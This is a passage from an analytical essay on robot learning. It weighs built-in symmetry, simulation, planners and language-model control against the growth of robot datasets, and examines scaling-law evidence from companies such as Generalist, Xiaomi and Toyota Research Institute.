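*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that, among networks that predict the forces between atoms, error fell faster with scale in those with more symmetry built in, so the advantage of built-in symmetry grew. However, Brehmer and colleagues recount that the developers of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 protein-folding model, found no benefit from equivariant networks and used augmented data instead.

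Built-in symmetry can therefore remain useful at scale, contrary to the common intuition. The benefit lasted for forces between atoms, which obey their symmetries exactly. A robot's task usually obeys its symmetries only roughly, and in the robot experiments the benefit mostly faded within a thousand demonstrations. None of these experiments used a policy as large as the ones robot companies now train, so it is still unclear how much built-in symmetry would help those larger policies.

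### Learning to walk in a physics engine

Engineers can also build physics into the simulation where a robot trains. A physics engine is a program that calculates how a robot will move over the next few milliseconds, given its masses, joints and motors and the friction under its feet. A policy learns to control the simulated robot by trial and error, earning reward for moving at the requested speed and losing it for falling or wasting energy. Engineers run thousands of copies of the simulation at once and vary the friction, weights and motor strengths between them, hoping that the real values lie within the ranges they cover. They then copy the trained policy onto the real robot.

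Training in simulation has worked very well for walking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single graphics processor, and on uneven ground in about 20. According to *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study by Berman, Ilie and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, trained walking policies are now widely available for most commercial four-legged robots.

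Handling objects has been harder to learn this way, probably for several reasons. The manufacturer knows the robot's body in detail, and the ground is mostly stiff, so a simulator can model walking fairly accurately. A household robot meets thousands of objects of unknown weight and slipperiness, and some of them, like towels, change shape. Small errors in simulated contact also matter more, because a robot whose foot slips by a centimetre can recover on the next step, but one that lets a glass slip may drop it.

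Walking and manipulation also differ in their goals. One reward, for moving at a set speed without falling, covers most walking, but folding a shirt and loading a dishwasher each need their own reward and simulated scene. Finally, a robot can walk over ordinary ground using little more than its joint readings and sense of balance, but it generally has to see an object to pick it up, and simulated images look different from real ones.

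Simulation can still be useful for training robot hands. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while a conventional program chose the moves. The training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, and the real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. That is impressive, but the hand handled only one object, whose shape the engineers knew exactly, so the result is not encouraging for robots that would have to handle the varied objects in a kitchen.

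### Planning with learned perception

Another way to combine the two approaches is to let learned models identify objects and leave the rest to a planner. In task and motion planning, engineers describe each action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes. Picking up a cup, for example, requires an empty hand and ends with the cup in that hand. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, then checks whether each step is geometrically possible, such as whether the arm can reach the cup without hitting the shelf. If a step is impossible, the planner tries another sequence. This method needs no demonstrations of the task, but it needs a correct account of what is in the room.

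*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay in the itcanthink newsletter, describes a contest won by a model-based method that used learned vision to recognise objects from their names. In the contest, called the HomeRobot challenge, a robot had to find a requested object in a home, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. About 60 teams submitted programs for simulated homes, and the organisers briefly tried three of the programs in a real apartment. The same method won in both settings. The essay's author, who helped to run the challenge at Meta, writes that the task was "pretty hard for learning-based methods".

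The challenge took place in 2023, before most of today's large robot policies existed, so its result may no longer hold. A more recent example is TiPToP, a task and motion planner that relies on large pretrained models. The essay names it among the hybrid methods in the results for MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated tasks from the research institute Ai2, some of them for mobile robots. Learned policies dominate two other leaderboards, which consist mostly of pick-and-place tasks.

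The essay suggests that data is part of the reason. The learned policies that do well on the narrower tasks were trained on large, well-studied datasets, while the MolmoSpaces data has been studied less. Planners may do best where learned policies have the least data to learn from. If so, the planners' lead on a task could disappear once someone records enough demonstrations of it.

### Language models at the controls

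Berman and colleagues tested how well general-purpose language models could control robots without robotics training. They connected twelve models to simulated robots, and some to a real quadruped, through several control interfaces. A model could set motor forces directly, write a control program in Python, train a policy by trial and error, or give instructions to a pretrained policy.

The interface mattered as much as the model. No model ever got the simulated Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor, although newer ones were getting better at keeping it balanced. The models could control humanoids only through higher-level interfaces, where a pretrained policy handled the physics. Given four hours and, by default, at most 32 simulated copies of the robot at a time, the better models trained policies that could stand a quadruped up, but none trained one that could do the same for the humanoid.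 With a ready-made walking policy, the best models could steer the quadruped through simple navigation tasks.

Results with a robot arm followed the same pattern. On 40 kitchen tasks, language models that chose each hand movement succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They all did much better when they could accept or change movements proposed by MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. But every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. Adding a language model helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself, and only if the language model was one of the stronger ones.

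The models gained a lot from one small piece of built-in geometry, a cursor they could move over the camera image to read off the object and distance at that point. With the cursor, the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. Telling a walking robot its compass heading also helped every model tested, but depth maps and most other visual aids did little.

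This is good evidence that general world knowledge learned from text and images doesn't replace a low-level controller. It is weaker evidence for building in physics, because MolmoAct learned its movements from demonstrations. The legged-robot tests also favored the language models, since the researchers paused the simulator while the models chose each action. Controlling the legs directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one.

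### Priors from invented mathematics

The most unusual experiment removed robots from pretraining altogether. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a small transformer on millions of artificial datasets that a computer generated from mathematical rules. Some came from random decision problems with rewards to collect. Others came from systems of the form

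xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + bₐ + ε

where x is the state of the system, A makes it change slowly, bₐ is a fixed push that depends on the chosen action a, and ε is a little random noise. The rules contained no arms, cameras or household objects.

The researchers then gave the model recordings from eleven simulated and four real task sets. The real ones came from a car, a robot arm, a pair of drones and a quadruped. The model received half of each stretch of recording, including the actions, and had to predict the actions in the other half without further training. On the real data, it predicted the correct action out of 64 about 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing and 4% for a model pretrained on general-purpose artificial tables. On six of the simulated task sets, each with nine possible actions, it was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

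On the real recordings, the slowly changing systems alone did as well as the full mixture. The useful prior may therefore have been little more than the assumption that physical things tend to move smoothly. This is true of nearly every robot, which would explain why the prior carried over to such different machines.

A comparison model trained on real and simulated robot data was far better on the datasets it had trained on, but did no better than chance on the others. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues caution that their models were small and that larger ones might not fail so badly. The main model predicted recorded actions and never controlled a robot, and its average error on the real data was still 71% of what random guessing would give. When the researchers trained it further on real data, a model trained from scratch overtook it on some datasets after 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The drone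 recordings have 20 steps a second, so that is about one to four minutes of flight.

### Where structure helps and where it gets in the way

In these experiments, built-in structure helped most when a robot had between 5 and a few hundred demonstrations and engineers understood the relevant geometry or physics. It often added little once demonstrations were plentiful, although sometimes only because the test had become too easy to show a difference.

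Built-in symmetry can also do harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "push object to the left". If someone rotates the scene 180 degrees and nothing in view marks which way is left, an equivariant policy will push the object to the right. According to *SymVD* (2026), symmetry can also make trial-and-error learning harder because it narrows what the policy explores. The paper proposes combining a learned prior with a built-in one by using a large vision-language-action model to teach a smaller equivariant policy.

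Built-in structure could therefore relieve only part of a data shortage. It could let a robot learn a new task in a new position from much less data, which matters to a company that sets up robots for one customer after another. It helps much less with unfamiliar objects and materials, because nobody has written down a symmetry that relates a towel to a glass.

Like Google's RT-2, the humanoid that Syarubany and Yoo studied already had structure outside the policy learned from demonstrations. That policy controlled only where the robot walked and what it did with its hands. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, moved the legs, and the robot calculated its arm joint angles using ordinary geometry. All five versions got the robot to the object, and their results differed only when it had to lift the object.

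## How much robot data exists and what it leaves out

The forecast's second premise is that nobody can collect as much data as these robots need. Goldberg (2025) estimated this shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by then lasted about one year.

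### Turning tokens into years

Goldberg does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct for text. At 250 words a minute, and with about four tokens to every three words, a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. Reading nonstop for 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours, would therefore cover about 17.5 trillion tokens. That figure is realistic, since the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

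Data from teleoperation needs no conversion, but eight hours of work gives "just eight more hours of data", as Goldberg told an interviewer in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). In his editorial, Goldberg concludes that at current rates it would take 100,000 years to collect a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's. He can't mean this as a prediction, because the rest of the editorial is about ways to collect data faster.

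By April 2026 Generalist, a start-up that trains robot foundation models, had over half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. It would need about 1,750 times as much to reach 877 million hours, which means doubling its collection almost eleven times. Even this comparison overstates Generalist's progress, because its recordings come from people wearing sensors, while Goldberg's single year came from robots.

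The size of the gap depends heavily on which language model one picks. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take only 1,700 years to read at the same speed, and Generalist's data is within a factor of 30 of that. At the other extreme, Potter cites an estimate that 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, which would take 1.7 million years to read.

It is also unclear why an hour of reading should count the same as an hour of robot work. Generalist's newest model outputs 100 actions a second, or 360,000 an hour. If each action counted as one token, 17.5 trillion tokens would equal about 49 million hours, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 1,750 to about 97. But a robot's hand hardly moves in a hundredth of a second, so a learner would gain almost nothing new from most of those actions.

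An hour of robot data can be of little use for training. In Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a record of a panel of Chinese robotics executives, Peng Pai, a co-founder of the robotics company Coowa, said that driving 100 kilometres along an empty road at midday might teach a model close to nothing, whereas one plastic bag at a market junction in rush hour could reveal that laser sensors and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Peng thinks many of the industry's targets, such as a million hours, are just converted from language-model token counts, and that nobody can yet verify or refute them.

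### How fast the collections are growing

The totals below come from Generalist's April announcement, the earlier *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Xiaomi (2026), and three accounts of other companies' datasets: *Genie Envisioner* (2025), Paxton's *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (2026), and O’Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

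| Reported | Company | Hours | Kind of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AgiBot | 3,000 | Robots |
| November 2025 | Generalist | 270,000 | People with wearable devices |
| April 2026 | Generalist | over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | 100,000 | People with handheld grippers |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | over 7,200 | Robots in real homes |
| September 2026 | Lightwheel | 100,000 | First-person video |
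| November 2026 | NVIDIA | 1,000,000 | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

Generalist's collection grew by a factor of about 1.85 in five months. If that growth rate continued, the collection would double every 5.6 months and reach 877 million hours in the spring of 2031. But the starting and ending totals also fit a steady 10,600 hours a week, close to the "over 10,000" a week the company reported in November 2025. At that pace, reaching 877 million hours would take about 1,600 years. Two totals aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, although the company described its collection rate as accelerating.

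Extrapolating from the largest collection at any company, which grew from Generalist's 270,000 hours in November 2025 to NVIDIA's million a year later, gives a similar date, early 2032. But those two figures count different kinds of recording, and exponential growth from a small base often slows once the easiest data has been collected. Published figures for robots alone don't show such rapid growth. Xiaomi's 7,200 hours are fewer than Goldberg's one year (8,766 hours), though other companies may hold more than they disclose.

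Computing capacity would also have to grow with the data. In November 2025, Generalist's system could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so it would need 40 years to go through 100,000 years of data once.

### Whether robots need as much data as chatbots

Goldberg thinks robots will need much more than 100,000 years (877 million hours) of data because moving is more complex than writing. But an 18-year-old, who has been awake for roughly 105,000 hours, or 12 years, can tie shoelaces and wash up. People have advantages that robots lack, including whatever evolution built in, but their example suggests that dexterity in general doesn't require 877 million hours.

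Language models were also useful long before they had today's amounts of data. GPT-3 could already write advertising copy, as Generalist points out, after training on less than 2% of 17.5 trillion tokens. A robot company likewise needs only a machine that does a few jobs well enough to sell. Robots have to meet a higher standard in one respect, because nobody can undo a broken glass the way a reader can delete a bad sentence.

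Borrowing from models trained on the internet can't fully explain how robots manage with less data. Generalist (2026) trained about 99% of the parameters of its GEN-1 model from scratch, and after training on half a million hours of data, the model could learn several simple tasks from about an hour of robot data each. The company also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume.

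The 100,000-year figure is therefore a fair measure of how much smaller robot datasets are than text datasets, but the forecast depends on how far away useful robots are, and the figure is a poor guide to that.

### Driving the robot by hand

Teleoperated data comes from the robot itself, so it contains only movements the robot can make. But each hour of recording occupies a person and a robot, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

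Teleoperation also makes operators clumsy. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, they must translate their own movements into those of a distant machine, often without feeling any resistance. Generalist says that delays and poor views make teleoperated motions slower and less fluid than ordinary ones. A policy that copies these demonstrations also learns their hesitations.

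Handheld grippers avoid much of this. A person holds a copy of the robot's gripper, usually with a camera attached, and does the task directly. Software works out the gripper's path, and the robot learns to move its own gripper along similar paths. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a design from the Toyota Research Institute, Columbia and Stanford. Generalist uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands".

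Handheld grippers can collect data anywhere a person can go, without anyone having to transport a robot, but the data leaves out how the rest of the arm moves. A person can twist an elbow to reach behind a tap, while the joints of a robot with the same gripper may not bend that way. Xiaomi deals with this by training first on 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers and then on a much smaller amount that includes data from real robots.

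*Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) estimated in simulation how much performance is lost by training on human demonstrations instead of robot ones. The researchers gave a handheld gripper a distinctive colour so that a program could find it in each image and work out its position from its known shape. On average, policies trained on these demonstrations performed 88.1% as well as policies trained on robot demonstrations, and combining both helped. The simulation left out real friction and sensor noise, so the loss could be larger in practice.

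### Filming people and simulating robots

Goldberg estimates that all of YouTube amounts to about 35,000 years of video, which would cover only a third of the gap. Most of that video doesn't show people using their hands, and recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image is very hard. Companies have therefore begun to pay people to wear cameras. NVIDIA's recordings also track the head and hands continuously, which makes it feasible to map a person's movements onto a robot's joints. O'Shei notes that these recordings, like other video, still lack force and touch, and that they don't show the limits of any particular robot's motors.

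According to *Imitating What Works* (2026), videos of people are a good source for teaching a robot the motion that follows a grasp, such as tipping a jug to pour. They are a bad source for the grasp itself if the robot has two flat jaws, because a person wraps five fingers round the handle. The paper's method trains the grasp and the later motion separately.

EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of this kind of data costs about 100 yuan to film and another 500 to 700 to prepare for training. At those prices, 877 million hours would cost between 526 and 701 billion yuan, very roughly $75 billion to $100 billion. That is 13% to 17% of what companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. About 440,000 people, each recording for 2,000 hours, could film it in a year.

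That figure is too rough to use as a budget, because it rests on one person's estimate and a buyer would soon be paying for thousands of near-identical hours of dishwashing. But it suggests that the forecast's second link is weak if video of people counts as robot data. The link is much stronger if only recordings from robots count.

A simulator records every force and position in the scene exactly, and once engineers have built the scene, another hour of data takes little more than computation. But contact is hard to simulate, more so for grasping than for walking. Goldberg attributes this to small deformations and to friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface.

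Simulators are getting better at modelling contact between objects. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers now use them to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software. Rigid parts with known shapes are also the easiest to simulate. The Huxiu panel makes the more modest argument that simulation can supply data nobody can film, such as work inside a nuclear power station or the stresses inside a robot arm.

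### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, thinks researchers rely too much on data from simulations, videos of people and handheld grippers. Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* calls this surrogate data because it stands in for a robot's own experience. A model can transfer a skill from surrogate data to a real robot only where it treats the two as equivalent. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper or a simulated cup from a real one, so skills can transfer in fewer cases.

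Engineers can try to hide the difference. Scale Labs, for example, set a robot's overhead camera at the same height and angle as the camera on a person's head, and used hand tracking to estimate what joint sensors would have recorded. Levine objects that preventing a model from detecting differences also weakens its ability to use the details that make it good at generalising. He accepts surrogate data as a supplement to robot data. In an interview with The Peterman Post, he said the lesson of machine learning is scale, but that "you have to scale the right thing".

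Readers of the essay raised reasonable objections. One pointed out that tennis players build most of their skill through drills and need real opponents only after that. Another doubted that models would always outpace simulators, because generated images have become so realistic.

In a later paper, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch, Levine and colleagues added human video to the training of robot models. The video helped only once the models had trained on sufficiently diverse robot data, which fits the idea that such video can supplement robot data. However, the models' internal representations of people and robots became more alike as the robot data grew more diverse. From the argument about shrinking overlap, one might have expected them to diverge.

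Generalist's approach is harder to reconcile with Levine's view, because GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data. But GEN-1 still needed that last hour on a real robot for each task, and a wearable pincer is a very close substitute for a robot's gripper. The disagreement seems to be about how much robot data is enough. Both companies have built their businesses around their own answers, so neither is neutral.

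### Robots that pay for their own data

Goldberg's preferred solution is to collect data from robots that are already doing paid work. Most industrial robots don't produce useful data because they repeat the same weld or spray the same panel all day. General-purpose robots would produce varied data, but they don't exist yet. So Goldberg proposes starting with robots that do one task with many different objects, and using conventional engineering to make them reliable enough to sell. Their data then improves them and helps them learn similar jobs, which leads to more sales and more data, a cycle he calls a data flywheel.

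The engineering includes calculating joint angles from geometry, planning paths around obstacles and filtering noisy measurements. Engineers can test or replace each module separately, which is difficult with one large network. Goldberg does not dispute Sutton's bitter lesson and expects end-to-end learning to win eventually, but he doubts whether "the public (or investors) are willing to wait very long".

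His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels. In four years they recorded 22 years of data while handling more than 100 million packages, and the company used what it learned to move from sorting to stacking. The robots drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Waymo's robotaxis also call on remote operators in unfamiliar situations. If companies record these interventions, they get much the same kind of data as DAgger, a method that trains a policy on an expert's corrections to the policy's mistakes.

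The 22 years of data amount to 193,000 hours, more than Xiaomi had from handheld grippers, but they consist of repeated package handling, at no more than 7 seconds per package. A far smaller dataset that included towels would probably be more useful for teaching a robot to fold laundry. The plan requires each job to lead to another that is different enough to be informative but similar enough to be feasible. Two kinds of parcel handling are weak evidence that such a series of jobs would lead to kitchen work.

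If it does, the amount of data will grow quickly. A fleet of 100,000 robots working round the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. Levine has a similar hope. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks more about when the flywheel will start than about when robots will be finished. He said the start "could be very soon", and sooner for robots with narrower jobs. Levine and Goldberg largely agree about where the data should come from, and differ mainly over how much engineering the first robots need.

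Goldberg's plan matters to the forecast because it brings in revenue while the data accumulates. A company that sells parcel sorters can survive a long wait for a household robot better than one whose only planned product is that robot.

### The missing sense of touch

Brooks objects that most of this data is of the wrong kind, because video doesn't record what people sense through their skin, muscles and tendons. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and force.

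Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could still see and could feel the rest of her hand.

This is good evidence that touch matters, but she did light the match using sight and her remaining sensations, only much more slowly. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed might still be worth having at night in an empty house, but probably not on a production line.

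Teleoperation also captures more about force than Brooks allows. If an operator tells a gripper to close to 60 millimetres around a cup that is 70 millimetres wide, the fingers stop at the cup. Under a simple position controller, the motors keep pressing in proportion to the remaining 10 millimetres. A policy that learns to give the same command will also learn roughly how hard to squeeze. ALOHA, a two-armed system built by Tony Zhao and colleagues in 2023, recorded the operator's commands for this reason. Using only cameras and joint positions, it learned to slot a battery into place and open a small condiment cup, succeeding 80% to 90% of the time.

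More recently, in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, robots unzipped pouches, twisted lids off jars and pulled banknotes out of wallets. These tasks seem to need touch, but they are weaker evidence against Brooks than ALOHA's because the model also received "other sensor" inputs that Generalist doesn't specify.

Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why so many demonstrations involve folding. Folding towels and T-shirts takes little force and only a pinch grip, a camera can show whether it worked, and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as having a robot clean peanut butter off its own hand.

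Researchers have started to record touch. Brooks points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 centimetres away. When the wearer moves their fingers, the robot's fingers move too. Touch sensors on the robot's fingers record each contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The Huxiu panel mentions FTP-1, a touch dataset of about 3,000 hours, and says the bottleneck is the sensors more than the models.

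Those 3,000 hours are less than 1% of what Generalist had in April 2026. The RAI Institute notes that the internet lacks such data, and Brooks adds that people have long had ways to store and transmit speech and pictures but have none for touch. Any robot skill that really depends on touch will have to wait until someone builds the sensors and then records the data, which takes about an hour of work per hour of data.

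## What more data has bought

Robot companies now train on far more data than Google had for RT-2 in 2023. The forecast's third link, that progress slows, depends largely on how much each additional hour of data helps. Researchers usually describe this with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the results of models trained on different amounts of data.

### The cost of halving the error

The usual formula is

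error = (A / D)ᵃ

where D is the amount of data, A is a constant that depends on the task, and the exponent a determines how quickly the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if a is 0.5, 32 times if a is 0.2, and 1,024 times if a is 0.1. Each further halving multiplies the data by the same factor again. Many researchers add a constant, E, for errors that more data of the same kind can't remove. If a robot can't feel a glass slipping and drops one in fifty for that reason, it will fail at least 2% of the time however many demonstrations it learns from.

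The error in these curves is often prediction error, the average gap between the actions a policy predicts and those in recordings kept out of training. It is much easier to measure than the number of failed tasks because no robot has to move. But a policy with lower prediction error doesn't always complete more tasks. Suppose picking up a cup takes 1,000 steps. One policy is 1 millimetre off at every step, which gives a mean squared error of 1. Another copies the demonstrator perfectly except at the single step where it grasps the cup, when it is 20 millimetres off. Its mean squared error is only 0.4, but it misses the cup every time. Prediction error also gives little idea of how mistakes compound once the robot is moving.

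Small improvements can also matter more than they appear to. If a task has ten stages and the robot fails at each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. Halving the failure rate at each stage raises that to 60%, and cutting it to 1% raises it to 90%.

### Curves from 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling laws in 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13% of the papers had tested how success changed with scale. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to the failure rates in each experiment that had at least three data points. Across 131 experiments on data scaling, the curves' exponents had a mean of 0.276 and a median of 0.217. At the median, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data.

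With more data, robots improved much faster at tasks that were in their training data than at unfamiliar ones. The exponent averaged 0.389 for familiar tasks, where halving failures takes about 6 times as much data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones, where it takes nearly 90 times as much. This is a problem for household robots, because people will often ask them to do something new.

The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%, while Sartor and Thompson note that factories and homes often need more than 99%. At the average exponent, getting from 67% to 99% would take more than 300,000 times as much data, but the typical experiment covered only a tenfold range, so a projection that long deserves little weight. A close fit is also weak evidence for the curves, because they have three adjustable parameters and can pass almost exactly through three points even if the underlying relationship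 has a different shape. The averages also leave out the 13% of experiments whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot perform worse.

The data exponents for robots and language models aren't really comparable, because the robot exponents describe failure rates and the language exponent describes prediction error. The paper nevertheless uses the low language exponent, about 0.08, to conclude optimistically that robots gain more from scale than language models do.

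### From 2,500 hours to 20,000

Xiaomi has since run a larger experiment. It pretrained a model with 5 billion parameters on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then gave every version the same further training, mostly on robot data. Xiaomi chose four test tasks: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robots had trained on these tasks, but in other places and with other objects. The model succeeded 26% of the time without pretraining on actions, 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours.

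These results give an exponent of about 0.30, both over the whole range and over the last doubling, so the improvement had not begun to tail off. If the same curve continued, the robot would need roughly this much data:

| Success rate | Hours of pretraining data |
|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 20,000 |
| 90% | 400,000 |
| 95% | 4 million |
| 99% | 800 million |

By coincidence, the last figure is close to the 877 million hours in Goldberg's 100,000-year comparison. Generalist already has enough hours for 90%, but no company is close to having enough for 99%. The projection is based on only four tasks and could be much too high or much too low. It also assumes that companies change only the amount of data.

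Xiaomi also improved the results by using a bigger model. With 20,000 hours of data, success rose from 61% for a model of about 2 billion parameters to 79% for one of about 10 billion. That 18-point gain was almost as large as the 22 points Xiaomi gained from eight times as much data, even though model size had made less difference to prediction error. A bigger model costs more to run but doesn't require recording more data.

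The full model, pretrained on 100,000 hours, could also learn new tasks from little data. Xiaomi reports that the model succeeded 75% of the time on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, with an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task. With the same data, an older model from Physical Intelligence, π0.5, succeeded 40% of the time. Each task had only ten trials, so one trial changes a task's score by 10 percentage points.

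### Three models from Generalist

Generalist reported a scaling law for its GEN-0 model in November 2025. The company pretrained versions on different amounts of data, then trained each on 16 sets of tasks, some of which came from business partners. Prediction error fell on all 16 as the pretraining data grew. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Success rates on real robots also rose in tests where evaluators did not know which model they were watching. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, required all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

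Generalist also found that prediction error alone was not enough to choose between models. It scored them on a second measure, reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises predictions far from the demonstrator's action but gives some credit for variety among them. Models that scored well on both measures tended to do best after further training on demonstrations. Models with high prediction error but a good score on the second measure tended to keep several ways of doing a task, which can help when a robot later learns by trial and error.

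In April 2026 Generalist announced that its next model, GEN-1, had raised average success from 64% to 99%. The average covers three tasks that the company chose:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

More data probably explains little of the jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1. Generalist's data collection had less than doubled between the two models. At the average exponent in Sartor and Thompson's survey, that increase would have raised success from 64% to about 70%. The company also used more computation, reinforcement learning, a new form of human guidance and better methods for running the model. This weakens both the forecast, which assumes that progress depends mainly on data, and any claim that GEN-1 proves the value of data alone.

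The results are still impressive. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which a policy that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would do about once in 70 million attempts. But these were simple, repetitive jobs, and Generalist acknowledges that it could not reach 99% on every task. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so at 99% it would fail about once every 26 minutes. That may be good enough if someone is nearby to help, as with Ambi's parcel sorters.

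GEN-1.5, which Generalist announced in August 2026, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. An operator puts the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the model's parameters stay the same. Generalist reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar. Five minutes of demonstrations and ten small adjustments to the parameters raised this to 83%. The company had not trained the model to learn from single examples, and says skills learned this way are more brittle than those learned through further training.

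The robotics company Skild AI is also working on this ability. According to NVIDIA, its S1 model can attempt unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes, such as making pancakes, after seeing one video. In one test, the team had a robot potting a plant 11 minutes after recording a person doing it.

One would expect this if learned priors follow the formula for priors and data. Generalist spent half a million hours on pretraining so that each new task would need only seconds or minutes of data. A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over every task the robot learns. But it would still have to collect much more data for each task that the robot must get right nearly every time.

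### A blind comparison at Toyota

The best-controlled test of pretraining is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained from scratch on one task. The pretraining data covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, plus public datasets. Evaluators ran the policies in random order across 1,800 trials on real robots, without knowing which policy they were testing. Before each trial, they arranged the objects to match a reference picture so that every policy faced the same scene. The researchers also ran most simulated tests 200 times per task and policy.

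After further training on a task, the pretrained policies did better overall than the single-task ones, and more consistently so when conditions changed. Of 16 familiar simulated tasks, they were clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered ones. On new simulated tasks, they matched a policy trained from scratch with less than 30% as much task data. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, they did better than a policy trained from scratch while using only 15% as much task data.

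Pretraining therefore reduced the data needed for a new task by a factor of roughly three to seven. Wang and colleagues tested a policy with built-in symmetry and 3D vision, and it did better with 100 demonstrations than an ordinary policy did with 1,000. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a learned prior and a built-in one can evidently save similar amounts of data. The learned prior also helped with changes that no simple symmetry covers.

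Without further training on the task, the pretrained policies were no better overall than the single-task ones, and on real robots under normal conditions they were worse. Even after further training, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials of one simulated task, turning a cup upside down. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have made pretraining look less useful than it is.

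*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* also varied the amount of pretraining. When the policies had only 15% of the available task data, they improved steadily as the researchers added pretraining tasks. When task data was plentiful, less pretraining could be enough.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

A robot can also use skills that other robots have learned. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that learned to fold shirts mostly from demonstrations on small, light robots. It succeeded 80% of the time on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, even though the company had no demonstrations of folding with those arms. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts.

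The model did more than repeat recorded motions. The teleoperators who recorded the demonstrations had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited those arms better. However, matching the teleoperators is easier than matching people who use their own hands, and the teleoperators would presumably have improved with practice.

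Some of this ability came from web data. A separate image generator pretrained on that data drew what the scene should look like a few moments later, and the robot worked towards that picture. This improved its folding on the unfamiliar arms. RT-2 had used web knowledge mainly to recognise objects and understand instructions, but here it also helped the robot decide how to move.

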